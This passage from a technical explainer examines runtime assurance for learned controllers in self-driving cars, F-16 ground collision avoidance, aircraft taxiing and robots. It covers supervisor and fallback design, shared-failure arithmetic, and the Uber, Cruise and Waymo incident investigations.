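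Li and colleagues drove 16 routes in CARLA five times each and calculated 95 percent confidence intervals. With the supervisor, the average driving score rose from 32.5 to 34.1 for the original model and from 32.5 to 33.2 for a version with additional training. Both gains were well within the uncertainty. The team then examined the logs of 96 runs with the additionally trained model and found that neither switching condition was ever met, so only the safety layer's two caps could have affected the driving.

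The caps may also have done harm. When the team gave the model more detailed instructions, its score rose to 40.5, but adding the supervisor reduced it to 35.7. Li and colleagues explain that with these instructions the model detected hazards in advance and steered harder to avoid them, so the cap restricted its evasive maneuvers. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't repeat the test without the caps, and the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly.

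A second safety layer intervened too much. It braked hard whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds, and the score dropped from 32.5 to 22.0. The car kept stopping and starting and ran out of time on its routes.

Ordinary driving can trigger such a rule. Suppose a car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², to stop 3 m behind a stationary vehicle. At 6 m/s, it is 12 m away, so it would hit the vehicle in two seconds if it stopped braking. From then until it has slowed to 2 m/s, the time to collision stays below two seconds, although the car is stopping normally. Mosaic also checks two seconds ahead, but it uses the planned path, which already includes the braking. It made an emergency stop in only 0.12 percent of time steps.

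LMDrive's low scores show that it made many mistakes a supervisor could have caught, but the two switching conditions covered none of them on these routes. Dynamic Simplex was tested in the same simulator, and its supervisor switched several times per run because its conditions included the weather, traffic and sensor faults.

### What NVIDIA discloses about its production system

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software consists of the two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA mentioned earlier. A stack is the whole chain of driving software, from sensor data to planned path. In the end-to-end stack, a neural network does all of this. The classical stack, which NVIDIA describes as safety-certified, has a separate component for each task, so engineers can test them individually. According to NVIDIA, the end-to-end stack does the core driving and the classical stack adds guardrails.

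In The Verge's *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026), Xinzhou Wu, the head of NVIDIA's automotive business, gives the most specific account of how the learned and classical stacks interact. Both run in the car at the same time. At every frame, the software compares their trajectories, and the classical stack checks whether the neural network's trajectory is safe. SafetyNet and Mosaic use a similar check.

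According to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to the simpler system when the AI is not very confident. Ali Kani, a vice president at NVIDIA, gave another example to the writer Ksenia Se during a test drive in San Francisco. The neural network may detect a gap and plan a right turn at a red light, but the classical stack blocks the turn where a sign forbids it.

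These accounts are compatible, since a supervisor can check for collisions, low confidence and traffic violations. But they leave out the details that determine how well switching works: how far the two trajectories may differ before the supervisor intervenes, how it measures confidence, and the rule for returning control. They also don't specify whether the car then follows the classical stack's trajectory, brakes, or continues with a corrected version of the network's plan. Comparing trajectories is also not a safety check by itself, because two planners can choose different safe paths, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

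The classical stack has its own perception software, which could be an advantage over the systems tested in nuPlan. If the neural network misses a pedestrian, a supervisor that identifies objects separately may still detect the person. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the design provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. But both stacks could fail together if they rely on the same cameras, and Se notes that NVIDIA and Mercedes mention no lidar in the current CLA.

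The safety check's delay may be another difficulty. Wu says classical stacks usually need several hundred milliseconds to get from sensor data to an output, while NVIDIA's neural network needs less than 100. If the check took 300 milliseconds, a car at 15 m/s would travel 4.5 m before the supervisor could react to something new. Wu doesn't say whether the safety check in the CLA is this slow.

NVIDIA's evidence for the car's safety doesn't measure how well switching works. Kani points out that the CLA achieved the best overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car safety program. This score covers protection in a crash and functions such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. Kani also lists certificates for cybersecurity and the operating system, and a completed safety assessment of DRIVE AV by an outside inspector. None of these shows how many takeovers occurred,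 what share were necessary, or how many dangerous plans the supervisor missed. On the test drive, Se noticed brief hesitations and occasional braking for no visible reason, but a passenger can't tell which stack caused them.

The CLA's driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over, so the car has a human fallback as well as the classical stack. NVIDIA also plans to use the two stacks in cars without a human fallback. Wu says such a car must still be able to reach a safe place and pull over after any single failure, such as losing GPS.

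Mobileye has disclosed more about its rules than NVIDIA has, because it published the RSS formulas described earlier. Outsiders can check these formulas and calculate when a car that follows them must brake. But they can't learn from the formulas how often cars in traffic have to apply them, or how often the cars' sensors measure the distance wrong.

### Why rare crashes are hard to measure

The 166,806 time steps of Mosaic's nuPlan test add up to 4.6 hours of driving. A dangerous situation that arises once in 1,000 hours would have less than a 0.5 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of that length. Benchmark designers can improve the odds by selecting difficult scenes, but only for dangers they already know about or that someone has recorded.

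Some simulated rates are also based on few events. If the cars in SafetyNet's 80 hours of test recordings averaged 15 miles per hour, they covered 1,200 miles, and the rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles comes from only five or six collisions. That is enough to show a large improvement over 91.5, but another sample of the same size could easily produce a rate half or twice as high.

More simulation reduces this kind of uncertainty but doesn't correct errors in the simulator. Distelzweig and colleagues' learned policy had at-fault collisions in 0.5 percent of drives among copies of itself and 4.0 percent among vehicles using the car-following formula, and 100 billion steps of training didn't close the gap. A longer test among copies of the policy would only have measured the 0.5 percent rate more precisely.

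The supervisor can miss the same problems that the simulator leaves out. In nuPlan, for example, Mosaic's check was never tested with a camera that failed to detect a person. Le Large and colleagues also modeled Mosaic's scoring on nuPlan's evaluation. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing plans by nearly the same criteria as the test, although doubling or halving the weights changed the score by at most 0.33 points.

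Road tests avoid these problems, but they require very long distances. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, driving n miles without one shows with 95 percent confidence only that the car's crash rate is below about 3/n. Even with no crashes, SafetyNet's 150-mile test in San Francisco would rule out only rates above 20 per 1,000 miles. At the simulated rate of 4.6 per 1,000 miles, the car would have had an even chance of completing the test without a crash. If human drivers crash once every 500,000 miles, the car would have to drive 1.5 million miles without a crash to show that it is at least as safe, 10,000 times the distance of the San Francisco test.

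Safety drivers make the results even harder to interpret. They intervene when they expect a crash, so a test without crashes measures the combined performance of the learned policy, the fallback and the human. To estimate what would have happened without the human, engineers have to simulate each intervention, and the simulator's errors affect the estimate.

The software also changes too often for any one version to accumulate many miles. Wu says that NVIDIA produces about ten versions of its neural network a day and runs about five million simulated tests. Miles driven with an old version are weak evidence about a new one. A Simplex system has an advantage if its supervisor and fallback stay the same, because experience with them remains relevant. But a new learned policy may lead the car into situations where the supervisor has never been used, so takeover and false alarm rates measured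 with the old policy may no longer apply.

Takeovers are much more common than crashes, so even a short road test can provide useful data on them. Engineers can record each takeover and check whether the rejected plan would have been dangerous, as Pek did for the failed checks on the drives around Munich. A similar analysis of SafetyNet's 7.9 percent would show how much of the fallback's driving was necessary. Finding dangers that the supervisor missed is harder, because no takeover marks them in the recording. Engineers would have to search the rest of the drive for close calls.

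## How well does it work in robots and aircraft?

Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The system has been tested in real emergencies. However, it backs up a human pilot rather than a learned policy, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that it contains no machine learning. Its record therefore shows what a good supervisor and fallback can do, but not how well they handle a neural network's mistakes.

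### Pulling an F-16 out of a dive

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning a jet at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A spoken cockpit warning and repeated radio calls from the instructor had no effect. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

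Air Force Magazine describes an earlier case in which the system pulled a jet out of a steep strafing attack a split second before it would have crashed. That pilot was presumably awake and steering towards the target, which more closely resembles a learned policy giving the wrong command with high confidence.

The supervisor simulates the fallback, as in the implicit method described earlier. It predicts the path the jet would follow if it now rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5 g, then compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights plus a safety buffer. The pilot may fly as low or as steeply as the mission requires until the predicted path touches the buffer, at which point the fallback takes over.

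One recovery maneuver is enough for a fighter because its engine is powerful enough for a steep climb. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to building open-source versions, explains that slower aircraft climb less well but can turn quickly. Their fallback therefore needs at least three climbing maneuvers: straight ahead, left and right. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a popular rule is to wait until only one maneuver still works and then fly that one. The additional maneuvers give the pilot more freedom, just as a second fallback did for Jäger and colleagues' robot.

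### Why it waits until the last moment

Pilots who have to fly low will not tolerate a system that keeps pulling the jet up, so the developers needed to know when a takeover counts as a nuisance. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a hard recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. After each run, they rated the timing and their anxiety.

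The developers measured the results as "time available", the time left before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. A takeover with less time available isn't a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

To see how much height this leaves, take a jet whose wings are already level and whose speed v stays constant. In a pull-up at n times the force of gravity from a dive at angle γ, it loses a height of

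h = (v²/g) · ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)],

where g is 9.81 m/s². The table gives this height for a 5 g pull-up, along with the height the jet loses in the 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

| Speed | Dive angle | Lost in the pull-up | Lost in the 1.5 s before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 knots (206 m/s) | 30° | 142 m | 154 m |
| 400 knots | 45° | 305 m | 218 m |
| 400 knots | 60° | 508 m | 267 m |
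| 500 knots (257 m/s) | 45° | 477 m | 273 m |

At 400 knots in a 45-degree dive, the fallback must take over at least 305 m above level ground, but any takeover above about 523 m would be a nuisance. If the jet first needs a second to roll its wings level, both limits rise by 146 m. The range between these limits is so narrow that the system depends on an accurate terrain map and a good model of the jet. Pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives them less protection.

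Auto GCAS puts doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and avoiding the ground third. Shapiro explains in the Air Force article *Point of Recovery* that doing no harm includes never exceeding the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues list conceptual requirements that also rule out a takeover during landing or aerial refueling, at very low speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

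This order makes sense if a false takeover is dangerous or leads pilots to stop using the protection. In an example from the FAA VAIL project, a faulty orientation sensor could cause the fallback to pull the aircraft into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore does nothing if it can't verify its orientation data. One pilot told researchers that a single false takeover would probably make pilots switch the system off.

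When it is unclear whether to intervene, Auto GCAS leaves the main controller in charge, whereas a Simplex supervisor normally switches to the fallback. In Black-Box Simplex, for example, a check that takes too long counts as failed, and the vehicle follows its stored escape plan. The Air Force can leave the main controller in charge because it is a trained pilot who is usually right.

### How many pilots has it saved?

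The head of Lockheed Martin Israel credited the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Lockheed Martin, which co-developed the system, gives the same numbers on its *Auto GCAS* page. That page lists deliveries in 2019 and 2020 as upcoming, so the count may be several years old. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

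According to Shapiro, the Air Force once expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life, and all of these counts exceed that. The FAA VAIL project reports that the F-16 had no accident of this kind in the first eight years after the system was installed. Such accidents had caused 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, so their absence is much stronger evidence than a drop in simulated collisions.

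A save is also easier to verify than most takeovers in a car. The system records each activation and acts so late that investigators can usually tell what would have happened without it. In the Arizona case, they watched the recording from the pilot's display to find out whether the student or the software had pulled the jet up.

Before the system entered service, the Air Force Research Laboratory tested the recovery itself. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If the tests were independent and representative of real emergencies, the failure rate is below about 0.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The pilots could trigger the maneuver at any time instead of waiting decades for that many real emergencies.

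The Air Force is still extending the system. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) mentions upgrades that make it better able to activate before a sudden collision with terrain.

### Learned steering on a runway

Researchers have also tested runtime assurance on aircraft with a neural network as the main controller, although on the ground. Boeing developed an experimental system that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along the center of a runway. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a similar system with a camera on the wing and a network of about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The network only estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading error, and a conventional controller turns these two numbers into steering commands.

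Such a network can fail without any obvious sign, because a wrong estimate looks just like a correct one. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures of Boeing's network by generating runway scenes in a flight simulator. They traced several failures to their causes and removed some of them by retraining the network. But this kind of search finds only failures that the simulator can produce.

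A team at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, added a supervisor under Assured Autonomy, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. The team's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) sets two safety goals. The aircraft must stay on the runway or taxiway, and it should not stop on the runway unnecessarily. The second goal implies that the fallback could stop the aircraft and that the team also considered a needless stop on a runway hazardous.

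The supervisor combines several monitors that use conventional algorithms. Some check the network's outputs for problems such as values outside fixed bounds or estimates that contradict one another. Others check the aircraft's state directly, such as its position on the runway. These can also catch an estimate that is consistent but wrong, as long as the position comes from a source other than the network.

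Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* reports that the team also used formal methods to generate critical parts of the software and verify a model of the design. The design follows ASTM F3269, a standard for bounding the behavior of unmanned aircraft with complex software. In the demonstration, the learned component had a simulated defect. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, according to the Assured Autonomy project page. This shows that the design can catch a known type of defect, but measuring how often it misses dangers or raises false alarms would require tests with many different defects and long periods of normal taxiing.

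Taxiing also gives the supervisor plenty of time to react. An aircraft moving at 10 m/s with its heading off by 5 degrees drifts sideways at 0.9 m/s, so it takes 23 seconds to cover the 20 m to the edge of a wide runway. A car at 30 m/s with the same heading error drifts at 2.6 m/s and crosses the 0.9 m to the edge of its lane in a third of a second.

The Collins team raised the more general question of whether engineers can always find monitors and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the learned component. Checking whether an aircraft is still on the runway pavement is much simpler than recognizing a centerline in a camera image. A simple check that ensures safety is harder to find on a city street.

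Boeing has also demonstrated learned taxiing on a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, according to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*. The demonstrations were part of a project with the European Union's aviation regulator to work out the requirements for certifying such systems.

### Two controllers on one chip

Robots allow more direct tests, because engineers can provoke failures without risking a pilot. Nesti and colleagues tested a neural network, a supervisor and a fallback on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. Each of the two machines runs everything on a single chip, which a hypervisor divides into two isolated computers. (A hypervisor is a thin layer of software that controls which processors, memory and devices each operating system may use.)

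The neural network runs on the untrusted side. On the pendulum, that side has no access to the sensors or the motor. The trusted side measures the state, sends it to the network and reads back the proposed command. The network can therefore send a bad command or none at all, but it can't bypass the supervisor.

For the pendulum, the team approximated the recoverable region by an ellipsoid. The state x contains the angles of the pendulum and its supporting arm, and how fast they are changing. The supervisor calculates

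I = xᵀPx,

where the matrix P describes the shape of the ellipsoid. I is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. The fallback takes over when I reaches 1, and the network gets control back when I falls below 0.1. Because I grows with the square of the deviation, the pendulum must return to within about 32 percent of the distance to the edge. This is much stronger hysteresis than in the delivery robot tests, where the strictest setting was 89 percent.

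In the test, someone pushed the pendulum hard. The network's response drove it towards instability, the fallback restored its balance, and the network then resumed control.

Under this rule, the supervisor checks the current state, not the state that the next command would lead to, so a single bad command could take the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the fallback acts. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but chose not to predict the next state, to save computing time. They argue that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also sampled states on the edge of the ellipsoid, varying the model's parameters by 5 percent, and found none from which the fallback failed, though they note that this isn't a proof.

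The pendulum leaves little time for communication. The supervisor runs every 2 milliseconds and the control loop every 4. The supervisor took less than a thousandth of a millisecond to calculate I, but a round trip to the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements, so the slowest one met its deadline by about 0.02 milliseconds. The supervisor's check for missing outputs matters more in driving, where networks are much larger than the pendulum's, which had only 769 parameters.

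The rover is slower but has to deal with obstacles. Its lidar, which measures distances with lasers, delivers up to 300,000 points every 100 milliseconds. The trusted side reduces them to three distances: straight ahead and 45 degrees to each side. The supervisor uses only these, so a misread camera image can't affect its decision. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor commanded a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. At the network's top speed of 1 m/s, the rover covers 10 cm in that time. After such a stop, a human operator has to approve switching back to the network.

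The corridor was only about 2 m wide, so the team made the side safety zones smaller than the front ones to avoid many needless stops. They relied on the network's normal speed limit to make the smaller zones safe, which weakens the argument that the network doesn't need to be trusted.

These results are demonstrations and don't measure failure rates. Running the fallback on an isolated processor does address the cause of all 34 crashes in SOTER's simulated drone flights, where the computer ran the fallback too late. But isolation alone doesn't guarantee that the fallback runs on time. The trusted side of the pendulum has a real-time operating system, which can enforce deadlines, while the trusted side of the rover runs a stripped-down version of Linux. The rover met its 100-millisecond deadline in all 3,000 measured cycles, but this test doesn't guarantee that it always will.

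### Robots that cannot simply stop

The rover's fallback is easy to write because a wheeled robot can stand still. A legged robot at high speed may fall if it freezes in mid-stride, so its fallback has to keep it balanced while it avoids the obstacle. In *Agile But Safe* (2024), a design for four-legged robots, the recovery policy is therefore learned as well. The robot uses a learned value estimate to determine when to switch to it from the faster policy.

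This approach lacks the verified supervisor and fallback that Simplex relies on. If the value estimate is too optimistic, the switch comes too late, and the recovery policy may fail in situations it wasn't trained on. The two policies can still be safer than one, because the recovery policy has a narrower task and doesn't have to balance safety against speed. But only tests of the whole system can show whether they are.

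Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Many safety rules for these robots, such as "keep the knife away from the child", refer to objects and people, so a supervisor can't check them from joint angles alone.

Zheng and colleagues propose solving this with an explicit description of the scene, which lists objects, their positions and the constraints on them. A monitor can then use the description to check whether the robot is about to break the rule, and if so, a verified controller takes over. The description must include uncertainty and mark unclear observations as unknown, so that the monitor doesn't use guesses as facts. However, neural networks also help produce the description, so if they fail to detect the child, the monitor will too. The proposal is a research agenda, and its value depends on experiments that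 measure how often this happens.

### What carries over to the road

The closest parallel to Auto GCAS in a car is an emergency brake that acts only after an attentive driver would have braked. Based on the 1995 study, engineers could set its threshold by measuring when drivers brake in various situations and placing the takeover after that point, provided that it is still inside the recoverable region. The rule that worsened LMDrive's driving score braked whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds, with no such adjustment for normal braking.

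The Air Force's method of testing the recovery maneuver also applies to road vehicles. Dangerous plans may be rare in traffic, but engineers can trigger a takeover thousands of times on a test track, in wet and dry conditions and with different loads. This would test the fallback and the handover, but not whether the supervisor recognizes danger in traffic.

The aircraft's success also depends on conditions that a road doesn't provide. The ground doesn't move, and the F-16 carries a map of it, so the supervisor mainly has to predict the path of its own aircraft. A car's supervisor must also detect other road users with sensors and predict their movements. Even in the air, the companion system for avoiding other aircraft needs nine maneuvers, while Auto GCAS needs one. The tests with groups of simulated F-16s described earlier avoided part of this problem because one supervisor checked the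 commands of all the aircraft.

The Auto GCAS rule of doing nothing when in doubt also wouldn't work in a car without a human driver, because the unverified policy would keep driving without protection. The car's supervisor needs to respond to its own sensor failures, for example by slowing the car while it still has enough information to do so safely.

The other major difference is whether the vehicle can stop safely. An F-16 can't stop in the air, but once it has climbed away from the ground, it usually has plenty of empty space around it. The rover can wait in its corridor until an operator arrives. A car that stops in a live lane to avoid one collision may cause another. In the earlier worked example, an automated car at 30 m/s needed about 91 m to avoid a stationary obstacle on a dry road, and a human driver who reacts more slowly needs more. If the fallback stops the car just beyond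 a bend where drivers can see only 80 m ahead, the next car at that speed can't stop in time. On such a road, the fallback must keep driving until it reaches a shoulder or another safe place, so it must be able to steer, perceive its surroundings and predict traffic.

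## What if the supervisor or the fallback is wrong?

A fallback that has to perceive traffic can be wrong about it, and so can the supervisor. The safety proofs in the earlier sections start from a state x, but in a real car x is an estimate. The proofs show that the car stays safe if the estimate is inside the recoverable region and close enough to the true state, but they can't show that the estimate is that accurate.

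Suppose a pedestrian is standing 40 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, which leaves the car ample room to stop, but the detection network misses the pedestrian. The learned policy plans to drive on, and the supervisor approves the plan because it doesn't conflict with any object on the list of detections. If the supervisor switched to the fallback for some other reason, a fallback that planned from the same list would drive on too. In either case the car would hit the pedestrian, even though the policy, supervisor and fallback all processed their inputs correctly.

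A larger safety margin can compensate for a small error in a measured speed, but it doesn't help with the missed pedestrian, because the supervisor has no measurement of that pedestrian.

Zheng and colleagues propose that each perception component come with a contract listing the conditions it depends on, such as sensor quality and response time. The component should report when those conditions aren't met. This helps with failures the component can detect, such as a blocked camera, but not when a network wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence.

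### How shared failures change the arithmetic

A car with a learned policy, a supervisor and a fallback normally survives any single failure. A crash takes one of these combinations:

- The policy makes a dangerous error and the supervisor misses it.
- The supervisor catches the error, but the fallback fails.
- The policy is driving safely, the supervisor raises a false alarm, and the fallback causes a crash.

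The rate of undetected dangerous errors depends heavily on whether the policy and the supervisor fail independently. Suppose the policy makes one dangerous error per 10,000 hours, and the supervisor misses one error in 1,000. If the failures are independent, undetected dangerous errors occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours.

Now suppose that 5 percent of the policy's errors come from a perception failure that also blinds the supervisor. The supervisor misses all of those and one in 1,000 of the rest. With λ for the policy's error rate, m for the supervisor's miss rate and c for the shared fraction, the rate is

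λ · [c + (1 − c) · m] = 10⁻⁴ · [0.05 + 0.95 · 0.001] ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

This is about 51 times the rate for independent failures. The numbers are made up, but the table shows how sensitive the result is to the shared fraction.

| Shared fraction of policy errors | Undetected errors per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 million hours |
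| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 910,000 hours |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 196,000 hours |
| 20% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 50,000 hours |

A better supervisor hardly helps once failures are shared. If it missed only one error in 10,000, the rate would fall tenfold with independent failures, but by less than 2 percent with a shared fraction of 5 percent. No supervisor can bring the rate below λc, which is 5 × 10⁻⁶ here. For comparison, Hobbs and colleagues give 10⁻⁹ as the probability termed "extremely improbable" in commercial aviation. They also warn that runtime assurance doesn't replace some confidence in the main controller. One reason is that, in the formula, halving λ halves the rate whatever c is.

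The fraction of errors that are shared is hard to measure. At one dangerous error per 10,000 hours, collecting 100 errors takes a million hours of driving, and perhaps five of those errors would be shared. Indirect evidence suggests that assuming that errors are independent is unwise. *Mosaic*'s two planners, for example, failed the safety check together far more often than if their failures had been independent.

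The fallback adds its own risks. If it fails in one of every 100 real emergencies, that alone causes 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour, ten times the rate of missed errors if failures are independent. Needless takeovers could add another 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour if they happen once every ten hours and one in 100,000 leads to a rear-end collision.

A supervisor can also stop working without anyone noticing, because a failed supervisor looks the same as one with nothing to report. Suppose its hardware fails silently once in 100,000 hours. A robotaxi that drives 5,000 hours a year and has its supervisor tested once a year would then drive without a working supervisor an average of 2.5 percent of the time, which is 25 times the miss rate assumed above. A self-test every 14 hours would cut this to 0.007 percent.

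### The case for a simple checker, and its critics

"Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (Sha, 2001) models the probability that software completes a mission without failing as e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on getting it right. The formula is crude, but it captures the argument that budgets are finite. With a complexity of 1 and an effort budget of 10, a single program that gets the whole budget fails in 9.5 percent of missions. If three versions share the budget equally, each fails in 26 percent of missions and a majority fails in 17 percent, so majority voting is less reliable than the single program. If half the budget instead goes to the complex program and half to a checker and fallback with a tenth of the complexity, the complex program fails in 18 percent of missions and the simple part in 2 percent. If these failures are independent, both fail in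 0.4 percent of missions.

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, lets engineers assign the strictest requirements to a checker and lighter ones to the component it checks, provided they can show that the two are sufficiently independent.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers found the same cases difficult. A neural network and a short geometric check differ much more than two student programs do, but both can still fail at the same time, for example on a dark, wet night.

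Leveson argues in her later work, including *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), that many accidents happen even though every component meets its requirements, because the requirements are wrong. I find this criticism of the checker harder to answer, since a checker written from the same flawed requirements passes the same flawed behavior.

The checker also has to be simple, but a checker for perception may not be. Checking a list of objects for collisions takes a few formulas, but checking whether the list is complete seems to require a second perception system as capable as the first.

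### An obstacle detector that engineers can analyze

A checker can avoid this problem by doing a simpler task. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to obstacle detection. The car's neural networks still detect, classify and track everything around it, while the checker only determines whether something solid is in the way. It uses a classical algorithm that needs no training. The algorithm removes ground points from the lidar data and groups neighboring points that remain into obstacles. If it finds an obstacle that the networks missed and the car might hit, the safety layer brakes.

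Because every step is geometry, engineers can calculate the distance within which the algorithm is certain to detect an object, which nobody can do for a neural network. In a simplified example, a lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, and the algorithm needs two beams on an object. At distance D, the beams are about 0.007 × D apart, so at least two are certain to hit an object that is at least 0.014 × D tall. The algorithm is then certain to detect a child 1.1 m tall at up to 79 m. That is more than the 27 m takeover distance at 15 m/s, but less than the 91 m needed at 30 m/s. A person lying on the road, 0.25 m high, is certain to be detected only within 18 m, so the car would have to stay below about 42 km/h to guarantee stopping in time.

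Bansal and colleagues tested the design in closed-loop simulations of the driving software in which the neural detector missed obstacles. They report that the safety layer responded predictably, within the bounds of the analysis. The result supports the design only for missed obstacles, and simulated lidar data is cleaner than real lidar data in heavy rain.

The guarantee covers only objects that return enough laser light, which fog, spray and very dark surfaces can all prevent. The algorithm can't distinguish a drifting plastic bag from a rock, so it may stop needlessly. It also doesn't predict where a pedestrian will walk next. If the neural networks use the same lidar, a dirty lens can make both the networks and the algorithm miss objects.

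Separate sensors reduce this last risk, but they can still fail at the same time as the original sensors. Suppose an additional detector with its own sensor catches 99 percent of the shared perception failures in the earlier example. The rate of undetected errors falls from 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. But if bad weather blinds the additional sensor in a tenth of those failures, the rate is 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than four times as high.

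### Tempe, 2018: a deliberate delay

Official investigations of robotaxi accidents show how such failures combine. None of the cars described below is known to have had a verified supervisor and fallback, so these accidents do not test the Simplex architecture.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 accident report, the car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 m away, about four times the distance it needed to stop. The software kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it didn't recognize that she was steadily crossing the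 road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve hard. During that second, either the system was supposed to verify the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take control, but the operator was looking at a phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (17 m/s).

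Immediate braking at 7 m/s², the most the software allowed, would probably not have prevented the collision at that point. The car was about 22 m from Herzberg, travelling at about 19 m/s, and needed 26 m to stop. It would still have hit her at between 7 and 8 m/s, less than half the actual impact speed. The confirmation filters discussed earlier also delay the response, but one second is an extreme setting.

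The sensors therefore worked, but classification and prediction failed, and the delay then held back the response. The human fallback failed as well. The Volvo also had its own emergency brake, a simple, separate checker that Uber had disabled while its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the accident, and the brake avoided the collision in 17.

### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong fallback

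On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph.

According to Cruise's recall report to the US road safety regulator, the collision detection software classified the impact as a side collision, which made the car pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled 950 cars to change the software.

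The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for a law firm that Cruise had hired. It found that one of the car's side cameras could see the woman's legs the whole time, but the software didn't classify or track them correctly. In Exponent's view, an alert human driver would have known there had been a collision and would not have driven on.

Detection failed first. The software misjudged where the woman was, so the system selected the wrong one of two fallbacks. The pull-over maneuver worked as designed and caused further injuries. A fallback that moves the car therefore needs its own check that moving is safe, and after a collision that check must include the space under the car.

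### Fleets that stop together

Stopping keeps a car from hitting anyone, but many cars stopping at once can block a city's traffic. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing when an outage darkened traffic lights on December 20, 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests piled up and some cars waited in traffic for an answer. Remote staff advise the cars but do not drive them, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

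A simple queue shows how this can happen. Suppose 30 staff members each take 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 90 a minute. If 1,000 cars each send a request about once every 20 minutes of driving, the staff receive at most 50 a minute, and hardly any cars wait. If a blackout makes each car send a request after every five minutes of driving, only 450 cars can be driving at any moment (90 answers a minute times five minutes). The other 550 are stopped, waiting an average of six minutes per request, a problem that testing any single car would not reveal.

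Detection worked, since the cars recognized the dark signals, but the fallback failed because every car depended on the same staff. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park. According to Smart Cities Dive, the company planned an update to let the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". That should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check from some crossings.

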